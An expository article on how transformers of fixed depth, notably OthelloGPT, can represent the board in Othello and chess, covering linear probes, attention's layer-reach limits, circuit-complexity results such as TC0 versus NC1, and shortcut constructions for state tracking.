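# How Transformers of Fixed Depth Can Hold the Board in Othello and Chess

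## Why a readable board looks impossible for a model with few layers

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. Given a sequence of words or other symbols, it estimates what comes next. Researchers have also trained small transformers on records of board games, using only the moves as input, because games have an exact hidden state, which ordinary text lacks. After any list of legal moves, there is one correct account of what stands on each square, called the board state, and researchers can check whether the network's internal activity contains it. Working out the board state from a starting position and a sequence of moves is an example of state tracking, the general problem of following a situation through a series of updates.

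The board is readable in models of both Othello and chess, which is hard to reconcile with how a transformer computes. The network performs a fixed number of sequential steps, often far fewer than the number of moves in a game, but the natural way to work out the board is to play the moves in order.

### The two games and their notation

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Four discs occupy the centre at the start, and Black moves first. Each new disc must go on an empty square and enclose an unbroken straight line of the opponent's discs (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The enclosed discs then change colour. A player with no such move misses a turn, and the game ends when neither player can move. Each move fills one of the 60 squares that start empty, and discs never leave the board,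 so a game lasts at most 60 moves (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026, *From States to Dynamics*).

A game record lists only the squares played, such as D3, E3, F3. At the start White holds D4 and E5, and Black holds D5 and E4. Black's D3 encloses D4 and turns it black. White's E3 encloses E4 and turns it white. Black's F3 then encloses E3 along the row and E4 along a diagonal, and turns both black. The disc on E4 has changed colour twice in three moves, although "E4" appears nowhere in the record. To see that F3 recolours it, one has to know that E4 was white and D5 black at that moment. Later in a game one move can recolour discs several squares away, which is why Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, considers the board much harder to calculate in Othello than in chess.

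In chess a move shifts a piece, and the board state includes castling rights, any chance to capture en passant, and the side to move, as well as the contents of the squares. Source-target notation (UCI) gives only the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, plus any promotion, as in g1f3. Standard notation (SAN) gives the type of piece and its destination, as in Nf3, where N stands for a knight. From g1f3 alone nobody can tell what kind of piece moved, because that depends on what stood on g1, and so possibly on a chain of earlier moves. From Nf3 a reader knows that a knight now stands on f3, but usually not which square it left. The choice of notation affects how hard it is to track the board. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a report on language model design, gives chess as a natural example of state tracking and places certain notations of it in the hardest class. A chess game can run well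 past 60 plies, where a ply is one move by one side.

### What a transformer computes and what a probe reads

Most of the Othello studies examine the same network, OthelloGPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has eight layers and about 25 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At every point in a game, it predicts the next move from the moves so far. Nobody gave it the rules or any indication that the game is played on a board.

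Each move in the list occupies one position. At every position the network keeps a vector, 512 numbers long in OthelloGPT, which researchers call the residual stream. The vector starts as an encoding of the move at that position, and every layer adds its output to it. In each layer, attention heads (eight in OthelloGPT) first bring in information from earlier positions, with each head weighting those positions in its own way. A small feedforward network, the MLP, then recombines the information in the vector. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into a probability for each of the 60 possible moves. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, but the layers run one after another, so the number of layers, called the network's depth, limits how many computing steps can depend on one another in one pass.

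A linear probe tests what such a vector contains. The researcher collects vectors from many games in which the true board is known and, for each square, fits three weighted sums of the 512 numbers, one for each possible state of the square. The probe predicts the state with the largest sum. It is deliberately limited to weighted sums. Nanda points out that a powerful enough network, used as a probe, could recover the moves from the activations and work out the board itself, so its success would reveal little about the model. If a linear probe reads the board correctly in games that weren't used to fit it, the model has already done most of the computation needed to work out the board, though the probe alone cannot show that the model uses the result.

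Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes can recover the board from OthelloGPT's residual stream, with about 99 per cent of squares correct from the middle layers on. The probes reach this accuracy when they label each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move (mine/yours coding), and do much worse when they label it black or white. The mine/yours labels depend on whose turn it is, so a black disc is "mine" when Black is to move and "yours" when White is. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, describe this as an egocentric view of the board. Other researchers have used similar tools to recover boards from chess models.

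### Sixty steps and eight layers

The obvious way from a list of moves to a board is to replay the game. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write the general form of such a procedure as

*s*ₜ = *f*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

where *s*ₜ is the state after step *t*, *x*ₜ is the new input, and *f* is the rule for updating. In Othello *x*ₜ is the square of the new disc, and *f* places the disc and flips the enclosed lines. The thirtieth application of *f* needs the result of the twenty-ninth, which needs the result of the twenty-eighth, and so on back to the starting position. A full game takes 60 steps, none of which can begin before the previous one has ended.

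Nanda and colleagues point out in a footnote that a transformer that computed the board recursively would need as many layers as the longest game has moves. OthelloGPT has eight layers, and it cannot use all of them for the board because it must also compute which moves are legal. Even if each layer could apply three moves, eight layers would cover only 24 moves, less than half of a full game.

One objection is that the model could get the board at move 30 by fetching the board from move 29 and applying a single update. If the probes are right, the residual stream at move 29 already holds that board, and attention can fetch information from earlier positions in the sequence.

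### Why the finished board comes too late

A readable board looks impossible for a model with few layers because of limits on which layers attention can reach. In *information flow in transformers*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compares the network to a program that goes through a row of memory blocks in order at each position. At each block, the program writes an entry for its own position, reads the entries of all positions up to that one, and moves on without ever returning. It can therefore fetch from an earlier position only what that position had computed by the same stage. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) states that in a standard transformer, a representation at layer *l* can build on past representations from layer *l′* only if *l′* < *l*.

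Suppose OthelloGPT completes the board in layer 5. At move 30, layer 5 can read what layers 1 to 4 produced at moves 1 to 29, but none of that is a finished board. The finished board of move 29 is an output of layer 5, so the first layer that can read it at move 30 is layer 6. But layer 5 should already have completed the board of move 30.

A commenter in an online discussion of OthelloGPT's circuits made this argument and concluded that the model cannot contain a single self-contained component that decides which discs each move flips. Such a component would need to know who owns the discs now, which depends on earlier flips, so it would have to take its own past outputs as inputs. The information that earlier moves contribute to the current board must therefore be less than a fully computed board. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can also read which discs the latest move flipped,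 which is puzzling given this limit. Flips are the difference between one board and the next, so adding them up would be a natural way to keep a board current, but that method is recursive and a transformer cannot run it.

The pattern is easier to see in a model with only three layers, drawn as a grid with one column for each move and one row for each layer, with layer 1 at the bottom. Information can move up within a column. It can also move to a column further right, but only into a higher row than the one that produced it. Suppose the game begins D3, E3, F3, and each layer can apply one move to a board that it can read.

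In the first column, layer 1 applies D3 to the starting position, which is the same in every game and can be stored in the network's weights during training. In the second column, layer 1 can access the moves but not the board after D3, because layer 1 of the first column is still computing that board. Layer 2 can read it and applies E3. In the third column, layer 3 reads the board after E3 and applies F3. The disc on E4 turns black again only at this step. The fourth move would need a fourth layer, which the model doesn't have.

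Each finished board thus sits one row higher than the one in the column before, until the boards reach the top of the grid. Mozer and colleagues describe state tracking in general the same way: each new state has to sit deeper in the network than the last, until no layers are left. OthelloGPT would run out of layers by move 8. Yet a probe fitted to a single layer can read the board throughout a game, so the model cannot be working this way.

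When the model produces a game move by move, every layer's output for move 29 is in memory by the time it reaches move 30, yet the lower layers cannot use the results of the higher ones. nostalgebraist explains that this restriction comes from training, which processes all the positions of a known game together and so cannot make one position wait for another to finish. The calculation must be the same in training and generation, or the network would learn one procedure and then have to carry out another. The 2020 paper on feedback memory proposed to lift the restriction by giving every layer access to the past outputs of all layers. A model built that way can maintain a state indefinitely, but it has to be trained on the positions in sequence.

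### Why predicted moves do not serve as a notepad

A standard transformer does have one route from its top layer back to its bottom layer. When a language model writes out intermediate results, those words become part of its input, so the first layer at the next position can use what the last layer computed at the previous one. Mozer and colleagues describe this written "thinking" as one way around the limit on depth, although they regard it as inefficient.

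OthelloGPT has no such route for its boards. During training, and when researchers probe it on recorded games, the next entry in the list is always the recorded move, so the model's predictions never enter its input. Even if the model plays on from its own predictions, each entry is one of 60 moves and can carry fewer than six bits of information, while a board of 64 squares, each with up to three possible states, can take about 100 bits to write down. Training also doesn't encourage the model to encode the board in its moves. The games consist of random legal moves, so the best prediction gives every legal move equal probability, and a move drawn from that distribution carries no information about the board beyond the fact that the move is legal.

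The legality of a move gives a model clues about the board that it could use. Black's disc on F3, for example, shows that at least one line of white discs next to F3 ended in a black disc. But these clues are in the game record whether or not the model has calculated anything, and they don't supply a finished board from an earlier move.

### Three candidate answers

This rules out step-by-step replay, but a network may reach the same board, or most of it, by another method. There are three accounts of how eight layers could be enough.

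One possible explanation is that computing the board takes few dependent steps. Adding 60 numbers one at a time takes 59 additions in sequence, but adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes six rounds. Researchers call this kind of saving a shortcut. Mozer and colleagues note that for some update rules, a single function can take the starting state and all the inputs together and return the final state without computing the states in between. Part of the Othello board allows this. Outside the four centre squares, a square is occupied exactly when its name appears in the list of moves, so a model can check by looking back over the list once. Colours are harder to work out, as the example of the disc on E4 showed. Whether they also have a shortcut depends on the rules of the game. They may not, because under a standard conjecture some forms of state tracking can't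 be solved at fixed depth when sequences can grow without limit. Even if a shortcut exists, training may not find it.

The model may also be right only on games of ordinary length and kind. Tests on typical games might then never reach the point where a limited method breaks down. Cao and colleagues found that the probability OthelloGPT gives to illegal moves rises during a game, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58. This is consistent with longer games straining the method, but late positions also differ from early ones in other ways, such as having fewer empty squares, so length may not be the cause. They also cite work by Vafa and colleagues on an Othello model trained on championship games, which produced mostly invalid games when even a small share of its moves were replaced with other legal ones. The model trained on random games did not show this weakness, so if OthelloGPT does fail on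 unusual games, they would have to be stranger than these.

The remaining account is that the model sums many heuristics, which are local rules that are usually but not always right about part of the board. An invented example is "if a player has just taken F3 and E3 is occupied, E3 probably belongs to that player now". A rule like this needs the list of moves but not a finished board, so a layer can apply many of them side by side and later layers can correct the errors. This account would also explain how partly worked-out information can be useful from one position to the next. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh et al., 2025) supports it by matching individual neurons to readable rules about the board. But the post *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* tested and rejected one theory of how the MLPs compute flips. It presents this as mild evidence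 against the idea that single neurons carry out readable rules, but acknowledges that it tried only a very specific set of rules.

More than one of these accounts can be true, because the first concerns what the game requires, the second how far the model's competence extends, and the third what its weights do. A shortcut may consist of many local rules. For example, circuits that add two long binary numbers in a few steps check all the digits at once, instead of passing the carry from one digit to the next. For each digit, they check whether some lower digit starts a carry and every digit in between passes it on. Someone who examined these checks one at a time might see no method in them, but together they give the exact answer. If OthelloGPT's rules cover every case that can arise in 60 moves, together they form a complete shortcut. If they leave gaps, the model will read ordinary boards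 correctly but make mistakes on games that fall into those gaps.

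## What the theorems on constant depth prove, and for which games

If a conjecture in circuit complexity is true, models of fixed depth cannot do some kinds of state tracking. Circuit complexity is the branch of computer science that studies how many simple operations a calculation needs and how many of them must be done one after another. Its results apply to transformers, and one of them concerns chess directly. But these results are about sequences of unlimited length, and a game of Othello lasts at most 60 moves.

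### Circuits whose depth does not grow

A circuit here is a network of gates, each of which takes in bits and outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists use a family of circuits, one for each length *n*, and study how size and depth grow with *n*.

TC0 is the class of problems that such a family can solve when the depth stays the same for every *n* and the size grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The circuits use threshold gates, each of which reads any number of bits and checks whether at least *k* of them are 1. Because one gate can combine thousands of inputs, a shallow circuit can compute a great deal. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists sorting, multiplication, division and the sum of *n* numbers among the problems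 in TC0.

In NC1 each gate reads only two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to log *n*, so each doubling of the input allows a fixed number of extra steps. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most theorists believe NC1 is larger, but nobody has proved it.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that transformers with a fixed number of layers lie in TC0 if they use log precision, meaning that the number of bits in each internal value grows only in proportion to log *n*, where *n* is the input length. Intuitively, every part of a layer is shallow. An attention head computes a weighted average over at most *n* positions, and threshold circuits can add *n* such numbers at constant depth. The MLP performs a fixed calculation at each position. Eight layers therefore form a circuit about eight times as deep as the circuit for one layer, and a longer input makes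 it wider but not deeper.

Log precision gives a network enough bits to count over all its positions. Real networks store each number in a fixed 16 or 32 bits, so they can't keep counting as the input grows. Under a strict model of fixed precision, as He and colleagues explain, a transformer falls into a weaker class, AC0, whose circuits can't tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. This limit hardly matters for a game of 60 moves, since six bits are enough to count to 60.

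### State tracking as multiplication

In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) connect these classes with games by treating state tracking as a kind of multiplication. The elements are updates to the world, and the product of two updates is the single update with the same effect as the first followed by the second. A finite set of updates forms a finite monoid if it contains all such products and an update that does nothing. Reordering the updates can change the result, but regrouping them can't, since (*ab*)*c* = *a*(*bc*). A game record is then a sequence of updates, which theorists call a word, and tracking the state means computing their product. *Olmo Hybrid* writes the task as (δₙ ∘ … ∘ δ₁)(*x*), where *x* is the starting state and each δ is one action.

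The simplest example is a light switch that each update either flips or leaves alone. After any number of updates, the light has changed if the number of flips is odd. This problem, called parity, lies in TC0 because the order of the flips makes no difference. A circuit can count them all at once and check whether the total is odd.

Order does matter when someone shuffles five objects, so counting the instructions isn't enough to work out the result. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a monoid called S5, which is also a group because every rearrangement can be undone. A typical problem is to find where ball 5 ends up after a list of instructions such as "swap balls 1 and 3, then swap balls 3 and 5".

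David Barrington proved in 1989 that this problem is as hard as anything in NC1. His method encodes logic in shuffles. Suppose the order of two shuffles, *a* and *b*, matters. Then doing *a*, doing *b*, undoing *a* and undoing *b* rearranges the objects. If either shuffle and its undoing are left out, every object returns to its place. The sequence therefore acts as an AND gate, since it has an effect only if both *a* and *b* take place. With five objects, we can choose the shuffles so that the combined effect is a shuffle of the same type, which can serve as an input to the next gate. Repeating this builds a logical formula of any depth. With four objects or fewer, repeated nesting eventually produces shuffles that do nothing. Mathematicians call a group solvable if this always happens. Merrill and colleagues cite Barrington's general result, which covers every finite group that is not solvable.

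A problem is NC1-complete if it is in NC1 and very shallow circuits can translate every other NC1 problem into it. If a fixed-depth transformer with log precision could solve an NC1-complete problem at every length, TC0 would contain all of NC1. So if the two classes differ, no such transformer can compose arbitrarily long lists of S5 shuffles, however researchers train it.

### Five pieces on the back rank

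Merrill and colleagues show that chess contains the five-object problem. The five objects are a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. To swap the pieces on a8 and c8, Black makes six moves through the empty squares below them, while White moves one piece back and forth between a1 and b1.

| Black's move | White's reply | Black piece from a8 | Black piece from c8 |
|---|---|---|---|
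| a8 to a7 | a1 to b1 | a7 | c8 |
| c8 to c6 | b1 to a1 | a7 | c6 |
| a7 to c7 | a1 to b1 | c7 | c6 |
| c6 to a6 | b1 to a1 | c7 | a6 |
| c7 to c8 | a1 to b1 | c8 | a6 |
| a6 to a8 | b1 to a1 | c8 | a8 |

After these 12 plies the two black pieces have changed places, every other piece is where it was, and Black is to move again. Rooks and queens can both make every black move, since each runs along a row or a column, so the same list of moves works whichever of the five pieces stand on a8 and c8.

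The other swaps follow the same pattern. Any rearrangement of five objects takes at most four swaps, so each element of S5 becomes a fixed list of chess moves, at most 48 plies long if every swap takes 12. The problem in S5 is to compute the product of a sequence of elements. To translate it into chess, one replaces each element with its list of moves, without looking at the rest of the sequence, and joins the lists. In the version that Merrill and colleagues use, the problem is to decide whether the object that started in first place has returned there. On the chessboard, this means deciding whether the rook is on a8.

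A model that always tracked the chessboard correctly could solve a problem as hard as any in NC1. Because a chessboard has finitely many states, and NC1 circuits can track any system with finitely many states, chess tracking is also in NC1 and therefore NC1-complete.

### What the chess proof assumes

The proof depends on source-target notation, which omits the name of the moving piece. In standard notation, the first two black moves in the table would be Ra7 and Qcc6, with an extra c because the queen on e8 could also reach c6. The latest black move beginning with R would then give the rook's square, so one lookup in the record would answer the question. Merrill and colleagues note only that standard notation may make tracking easier. That this construction fails in standard notation doesn't prove that tracking is easy there, since another arrangement of pieces might still encode a hard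 problem.

The starting position is also part of the input. The authors point out that an ordinary game could reach it, but Black would have to promote three pawns to have four queens. A model trained on games from the usual opening position may never have seen a position like it.

The proof also assumes that the players can go on shuffling forever. It explicitly ignores draws, but chess has rules to stop such play. Under *Article 9* of the laws of FIDE, the international chess federation, a player can claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. According to the glossary entry *75-move rule*, the game is drawn automatically after 75 such moves by each side, unless the last one gives checkmate. Each complete swap takes 12 plies, so there is room for eight swaps within the 50-move limit (100 plies) and 12 within the 75-move limit (150 plies).

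Repetition would probably end the game sooner. The four queens look alike, so only five arrangements can occur at the end of a swap, one for each square the rook can stand on. Ten swaps produce 11 such positions, counting the first, so at least one arrangement must have occurred three times, which allows a player to claim a draw.

A capture or a pawn move resets the 75-move count and lets the players start shuffling again. This can happen at most 126 times, because the 16 pawns have at most six moves each and there are at most 30 captures. A game under the 75-move rule therefore can't last much beyond 19,000 plies, so a theorem about games of unlimited length describes chess without its drawing rules.

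The chess proof also describes the worst case. If TC0 and NC1 differ, every fixed-depth model gets some of these endless games wrong, but the proof does not establish how many. He and colleagues call a task inherently serial if every shallow circuit fails on some input. They distinguish this from a stronger condition, in which every shallow circuit fails on at least a fixed share of inputs once the inputs are long enough. The chess proof establishes only the weaker condition, under which a shallow model can still be right almost all the time. The probe results, by contrast, are averages over many games.

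He and colleagues prove a stronger result for shuffles themselves, using random sequences from A5, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. If a slightly stronger version of the conjecture holds, no circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size does noticeably better on long sequences than guessing, which is right one time in 60.

The proof turns a difficult sequence of shuffles into a random one. Between each pair of neighbouring shuffles, it inserts a random shuffle and its reverse, which cancel each other, then merges one into the shuffle on the left and the other into the shuffle on the right. The resulting sequence is completely random, but the original answer can be recovered from its product. A shallow circuit that did even slightly better than chance on random sequences could therefore solve every sequence by working on many randomised copies in parallel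 and comparing the results. This argument requires every step to be reversible. Captured chess pieces do not return and Othello discs never leave the board, so the argument gives no error rate for ordinary games.

### Why sixty moves fall outside these results

The hardness results concern what happens as *n* grows. If the conjecture is true, then for any depth and any polynomial limit on size, there are lengths at which every such circuit makes a mistake. The proofs don't locate the first of these lengths, which for an eight-layer network could be 50 moves or 50 billion. Merrill and Sabharwal note in their 2022 paper that the limits are asymptotic and that a transformer may solve such problems easily for small *n*.

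At any single length, the distinction between the classes disappears. Othello has finitely many possible game records, and a very large shallow circuit could store the right board for each. He and colleagues make the same point about circuits in general, which is why they fix the depth and the limit on size before asking how accurate a circuit can be. Requiring polynomial size doesn't restore the distinction, because it limits only how fast a family of circuits grows and allows any number of gates at one particular *n*.

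Such a table would be far too large for OthelloGPT's 25 million parameters to hold. The 60 squares that start empty can be filled in at most 60! orders, about 8 × 10⁸¹, though many of these would break the rules. So the question for Othello is whether a network of OthelloGPT's size can work out the board in eight layers, and only a theorem about networks of a definite size could settle it.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, come closer, because their result includes an explicit size and doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture. They study a chain of functions, each written out in the prompt as a table, where the output of one function is part of the input to the next. The tables appear in reverse order, with the last function to be applied standing first. The early positions, which hold the later functions, can't see what follows them and so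 can't find out which entry will be needed. Chen and colleagues prove that a model with *L* layers can't compute a chain of *L* functions if

*Hdp* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*))

where *H* is the number of attention heads, *d* is the number of values each head handles, *p* is the number of bits per value and *n* is the length of the prompt. One more layer makes the task easy.

For eight layers the exponent is 2⁻³², about one four-billionth. With *n* = 60 the right-hand side is about 1.000000001, while OthelloGPT's eight heads together handle 512 values, each many bits long. The bound could exclude a model of that width only if the number of tokens in the prompt had more than 11 billion digits. The task also differs from a game record, in which the moves appear in the order of play. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) gives an explicit lower bound on the error rate for composing two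 functions of specific sizes, but only for a single layer.

Strong lower bounds for transformers with many layers are hard to prove. Merrill and colleagues note that nobody has proved that even one problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0. Chen and colleagues avoid this obstacle by using the fact that each position sees only earlier ones. They argue that a comparable result for transformers that look in both directions would be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

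### Merging moves in pairs

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can track any system with a finite set of states, where the current state and the next input determine the next state. Tracking it through *T* steps takes a depth proportional to log *T*. For a board game, the method is to combine the moves with one another before applying them to any board.

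Because grouping doesn't matter, a network can merge neighbouring moves into pairs, pairs into fours, and fours into eights. Each merged item summarizes a stretch of play as a function that takes the board before the stretch and gives the board after it. At move 30, the first layer merges moves 29 and 30. The second layer fetches the summary of moves 27 and 28, which the first layer produced at move 28, and now covers moves 27 to 30. The third layer fetches the summary of moves 23 to 26 from move 26, and the fourth fetches the summary of moves 15 to 22 from move 22. By then, the summary at move 14 covers moves 1 to 14, so the fifth layer at move 30 can fetch it and cover all 30 moves. Applying the combined summary to the starting board gives the current board.

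Each layer uses only what the layer below has produced, so no position needs a finished board from an earlier one. The number of moves covered doubles with each layer, from 2 to 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Six rounds of merging are enough for a full 60-move game of Othello, since log₂(60) is about 5.9. If one layer can do one round, OthelloGPT has two layers left for working out the legal moves.

One layer per round is a demanding assumption. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) works out the constants for a design much closer to a real transformer. The network of Liu and colleagues had no residual connections and used unusual encodings of position. Merrill and Sabharwal keep the residual stream and use some layers to manage it, for example by clearing old values before writing new ones. They show that 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers are enough to recognise any regular language,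 where the brackets mean rounding up. A regular language is a set of strings that a system with finitely many states can recognise, so the task is closely related to state tracking. For *n* = 60, the formula gives 29 layers. A version that repeats one block of eight layers, with the same weights each time, needs 57, which is hardly fewer than replaying the game move by move would take.

The formula also gives the longest input that a given depth is guaranteed to handle. For 32 layers it is 64 symbols, although the paper's introduction gives 107, apparently because that figure leaves out the rounding. For eight layers it is one symbol. A network may find a method that needs fewer layers, so these numbers don't show that OthelloGPT's eight layers are too few. They do show that log₂(60) being less than eight doesn't prove that eight layers are enough. If merging two summaries took two layers,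 for example, six rounds would take 12 layers.

Liu and colleagues prove that constant depth is enough for inputs of any length if the system contains no non-solvable group such as S5. Their proof uses a theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, which breaks such a system into counters that return to zero after a fixed number of steps and memory cells that hold the last value written to them. A single transformer layer can run either kind of part for any number of steps. The parts feed into one another, so the depth depends on how many have to be stacked. If the system does contain a non-solvable group, as chess in source-target notation does, constant depth at polynomial width is impossible unless TC0 equals NC1.

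A constant depth can still be large. The depth in the general construction is proportional to |*Q*|² log |*Q*|, where |*Q*| is the number of states. With ten states that is more than 300, before any constant factor, so for 60 moves the constant-depth solution would be deeper than plain replay. Some systems need far fewer layers. Parity takes one layer, and Liu and colleagues track a walker on a line with a wall at each end in two layers, however long the line or the walk.

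### The cost of a summary

Pairwise merging is difficult because the summaries are large. A board holds little information, about 100 bits in Othello, but a summary of a stretch of play has to give the right result for every board that might have come before it, because the layer that produces the summary doesn't yet have access to the actual one. In the general construction, the summary is a table with an entry for each possible state, so the network's width has to grow with the number of states, |*Q*|. Liu and colleagues use a vector at each position whose length is proportional to |*Q*|, and an MLP whose width is proportional to |*Q*|².

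In Othello, the four centre squares can be black or white and the other 60 can be empty, black or white, which makes 3⁶⁰ × 2⁴, or about 7 × 10²⁹, conceivable boards. Many can't arise in play, but even a tiny fraction would be far too many. A general-purpose table would need a residual stream of roughly 10²⁹ numbers, compared with OthelloGPT's 512, and an MLP about 10⁵⁹ wide. For chess, a crude count of 13 possible contents for each of the 64 squares gives about 10⁷¹ boards.

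A summary can be much smaller when the updates have a simple structure, as they do for the five chess pieces. A list of five squares, giving where the piece from each square ends up, fully describes a shuffle, so there is no need for a table of its effect on each of the 120 possible arrangements. Merging two shuffles means looking up the entries of one list in the other. The 12 swaps that fit into 150 plies would take four rounds of merging. Tracking these shuffles is asymptotically as hard as anything in NC1, but it is easy for a shallow network at the lengths that the 75-move rule permits between resets.

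A network could also do without summaries and process the moves in blocks. Liu and colleagues mention a design with √*T* layers, each of which applies √*T* consecutive moves to the board. Eight layers of eight moves would cover 64 moves, enough for Othello. But unless the layers used the structure of the game, each would need a separate response to every possible block of eight moves. With 60 squares to choose from, there are about 60⁸ such blocks, or 170 trillion, which is nearly seven million times the number of parameters in OthelloGPT.

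Width is a poor substitute for depth when sequences grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show that a transformer of fixed depth remains in TC0 even if its width grows as a power of the sequence length *n*. At a fixed length, width can in principle replace depth, and the important question is how much width this requires.

Heo, Ngotiaoco and colleagues (2026), in *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models*, quantify both sides of that exchange. They study state-space models, which carry a running state along the sequence but, like transformers, process it in parallel. They restrict each layer to updates that give the same result in any order, so the model can capture order only by stacking layers. Even so, log₂ *T* + 1 layers are enough for any word problem up to length *T*, or seven layers for 60 moves. However, the size of the state in their construction grows in proportion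 to *m*^*T*/*T*, where *m* is the number of different inputs. With *m* and *T* both equal to 60, this is about 8 × 10¹⁰⁴, larger than a table of every order in which the squares could fill up.

Heo and colleagues also bound the error of a model that has too few layers for an exact answer. Over a short stretch of input, the error of their best *k*-layer approximation shrinks in proportion to ε^(2^*k*), where ε is a number below 1 that measures how strongly the inputs act on the state. If ε is one half, this factor is 0.25 for one layer, 0.06 for two and 0.004 for three. A few layers can therefore bring a model close to the right state. The bound applies to states that vary continuously, and errors can accumulate over longer stretches, so we can't use it to calculate how many squares of a board a model would misread.

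The enormous state size is also a worst case, for a system with no structure that a network could exploit. When the order of the updates does not matter, one layer is enough for a sequence of any length. Othello and chess lie between these extremes, and where they fall depends on how briefly each game's rules allow a series of moves to be summarised.

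## How many dependent steps each game needs

In chess written in source-target notation, 64 entries are enough to summarise a series of moves of any length, apart from a few special moves. For each square, the summary records which square its present piece came from, or that the square is now empty. Othello has no obvious summary of this kind, because whether a move flips a disc depends on the colours of other discs at that moment. Most of the comparison that follows is an original derivation from the rules and notations of the two games, with sources cited for results from the literature.

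### Tracing a chess piece back

Suppose a game begins b1c3, g8f6, c3d5, e7e6, d5f6, and we want to know which piece is on f6. The last move to f6 is d5f6, so the piece came from d5. The last move to d5 before that is c3d5, so it came from c3, and the last move to c3 before that is b1c3. No earlier move ended on b1, so the piece is the one that started there, a white knight. Finding this took three look-ups. Black's knight had also reached f6, with g8f6, but White's knight captured it, and the search considers only the latest move to the square.

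The same method works for any square. If the square last appears in the move list as a move's source, it is empty. If it last appears as a destination, we trace the piece back through its source squares to the starting position. The number of look-ups equals the number of moves the piece has made, regardless of how many moves other pieces made in between. We need the trace only to find the piece's type. Its colour follows from the last arrival, since White makes the odd-numbered plies and Black the even-numbered ones.

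In chess, the chain of moves made by a single piece is usually short. Games in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal et al., 2021) last about 75 plies on average, or between two and three moves for each of the 32 pieces. A pawn can make at most six moves. Longer chains come from pieces such as a queen that keeps crossing the board or a king in an endgame.

A network can shorten a long chain by doubling the distance it covers in each round. In the first round, it looks up, for every move in the record, the move that brought the piece to its source square. The record contains both squares of every move, so the network can do all these look-ups at once, without a board. In the example, it finds that the piece in d5f6 reached d5 from c3, and that the piece in c3d5 reached c3 from b1. In the second round, it looks up the arrival on c3 for d5f6, finds b1, and finishes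 that chain in two rounds instead of three. At this rate, *k* look-ups take about log₂ *k* rounds, or three rounds for a piece that has moved eight times and four for one that has moved 16 times.

This method stays within the limit on what attention can reach, because each round uses only results from the round before. It also needs far less width than the general shortcuts, since each move has to store only a square and a time. But one round may take more than one layer, because the network has to find the right square and also pick the most recent match. To read the whole board at the latest move, it needs the last arrival on each of the 64 squares, and a small transformer may have only eight or twelve attention heads per layer.

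### Moves that two squares do not fully describe

Castling moves both king and rook, but source-target notation gives only the king's squares. After White castles with e1g1, the rook from h1 stands on f1, although neither square appears in the move. The entry alone is ambiguous, because a queen or rook could also move from e1 to g1. One look back through the record resolves this. The king starts on e1, so if no earlier move left e1, the moving piece is the king, and a king can move two squares only by castling. It is just as easy to check whether White still has the right to castle on that side, because White keeps it as long as neither e1 nor h1 appears anywhere in the record.

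In an en passant capture, a white pawn that moves from e5 to d6 removes a black pawn from d5, although d5 doesn't appear in the move's notation. To recognise the capture, a model must know that both pieces are pawns. A white pawn on e5 has made at most three moves, and Black's pawn must have just made its first, so tracing them back takes few steps. Promotion makes tracking easier. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark for state tracking, explains that a move such as e7e8q specifies the new piece, so a trace of that queen can stop there.

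### Why endless shuffling is the hard case

The move sequences in Merrill and colleagues' NC1 proof produce chains of unlimited length. A black rook and four black queens repeatedly swap places, and each swap takes three moves by each of the two pieces. After the rook has taken part in 100 swaps, identifying it takes 300 successive look-ups, or nine rounds of doubling.

Chess has only 32 pieces, so in a game of *n* plies at least one piece makes *n*/32 or more moves, and a very long game always contains a long chain of dependent steps. Following individual pieces therefore reduces the number of dependent steps by at most a factor of 32. Doubling makes the number grow only logarithmically with *n*.

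A long chain isn't always difficult, however. In the same construction, White's piece makes six moves per swap, more than any black piece, but it is easy to identify because no other piece visits its two squares. The black pieces are hard to tell apart because they keep passing through the same squares. The length of a chain is therefore an upper limit on the steps needed, and a network may be able to use fewer.

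### What standard notation changes

Standard chess notation gives the type of piece moved, so one look-up of the last move to a square gives the type and colour of the piece that landed there. But the notation usually omits the square the piece left, which the model must represent as empty.

For example, suppose a game begins d4, Nf6, c4, e6, Nc3, Bb4, e3, O-O, where O-O means castling, and White now plays Ne2. White's knights on c3 and g1 are both a knight's move away from e2. The notation adds a letter to distinguish them only if both moves are legal. The knight on c3 can't move because this would expose White's king on e1 to the bishop on b4, so the knight that moved came from g1. To work this out, a reader needs to know where both knights, the bishop and the king stand, and that d2 is empty.

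Merrill and colleagues suggest that standard notation may make tracking easier. This therefore holds for the type of piece, but finding the square it left can require knowing what is elsewhere on the board. In most positions, only one piece of the right type can reach the destination, so the deduction is simpler than in this example.

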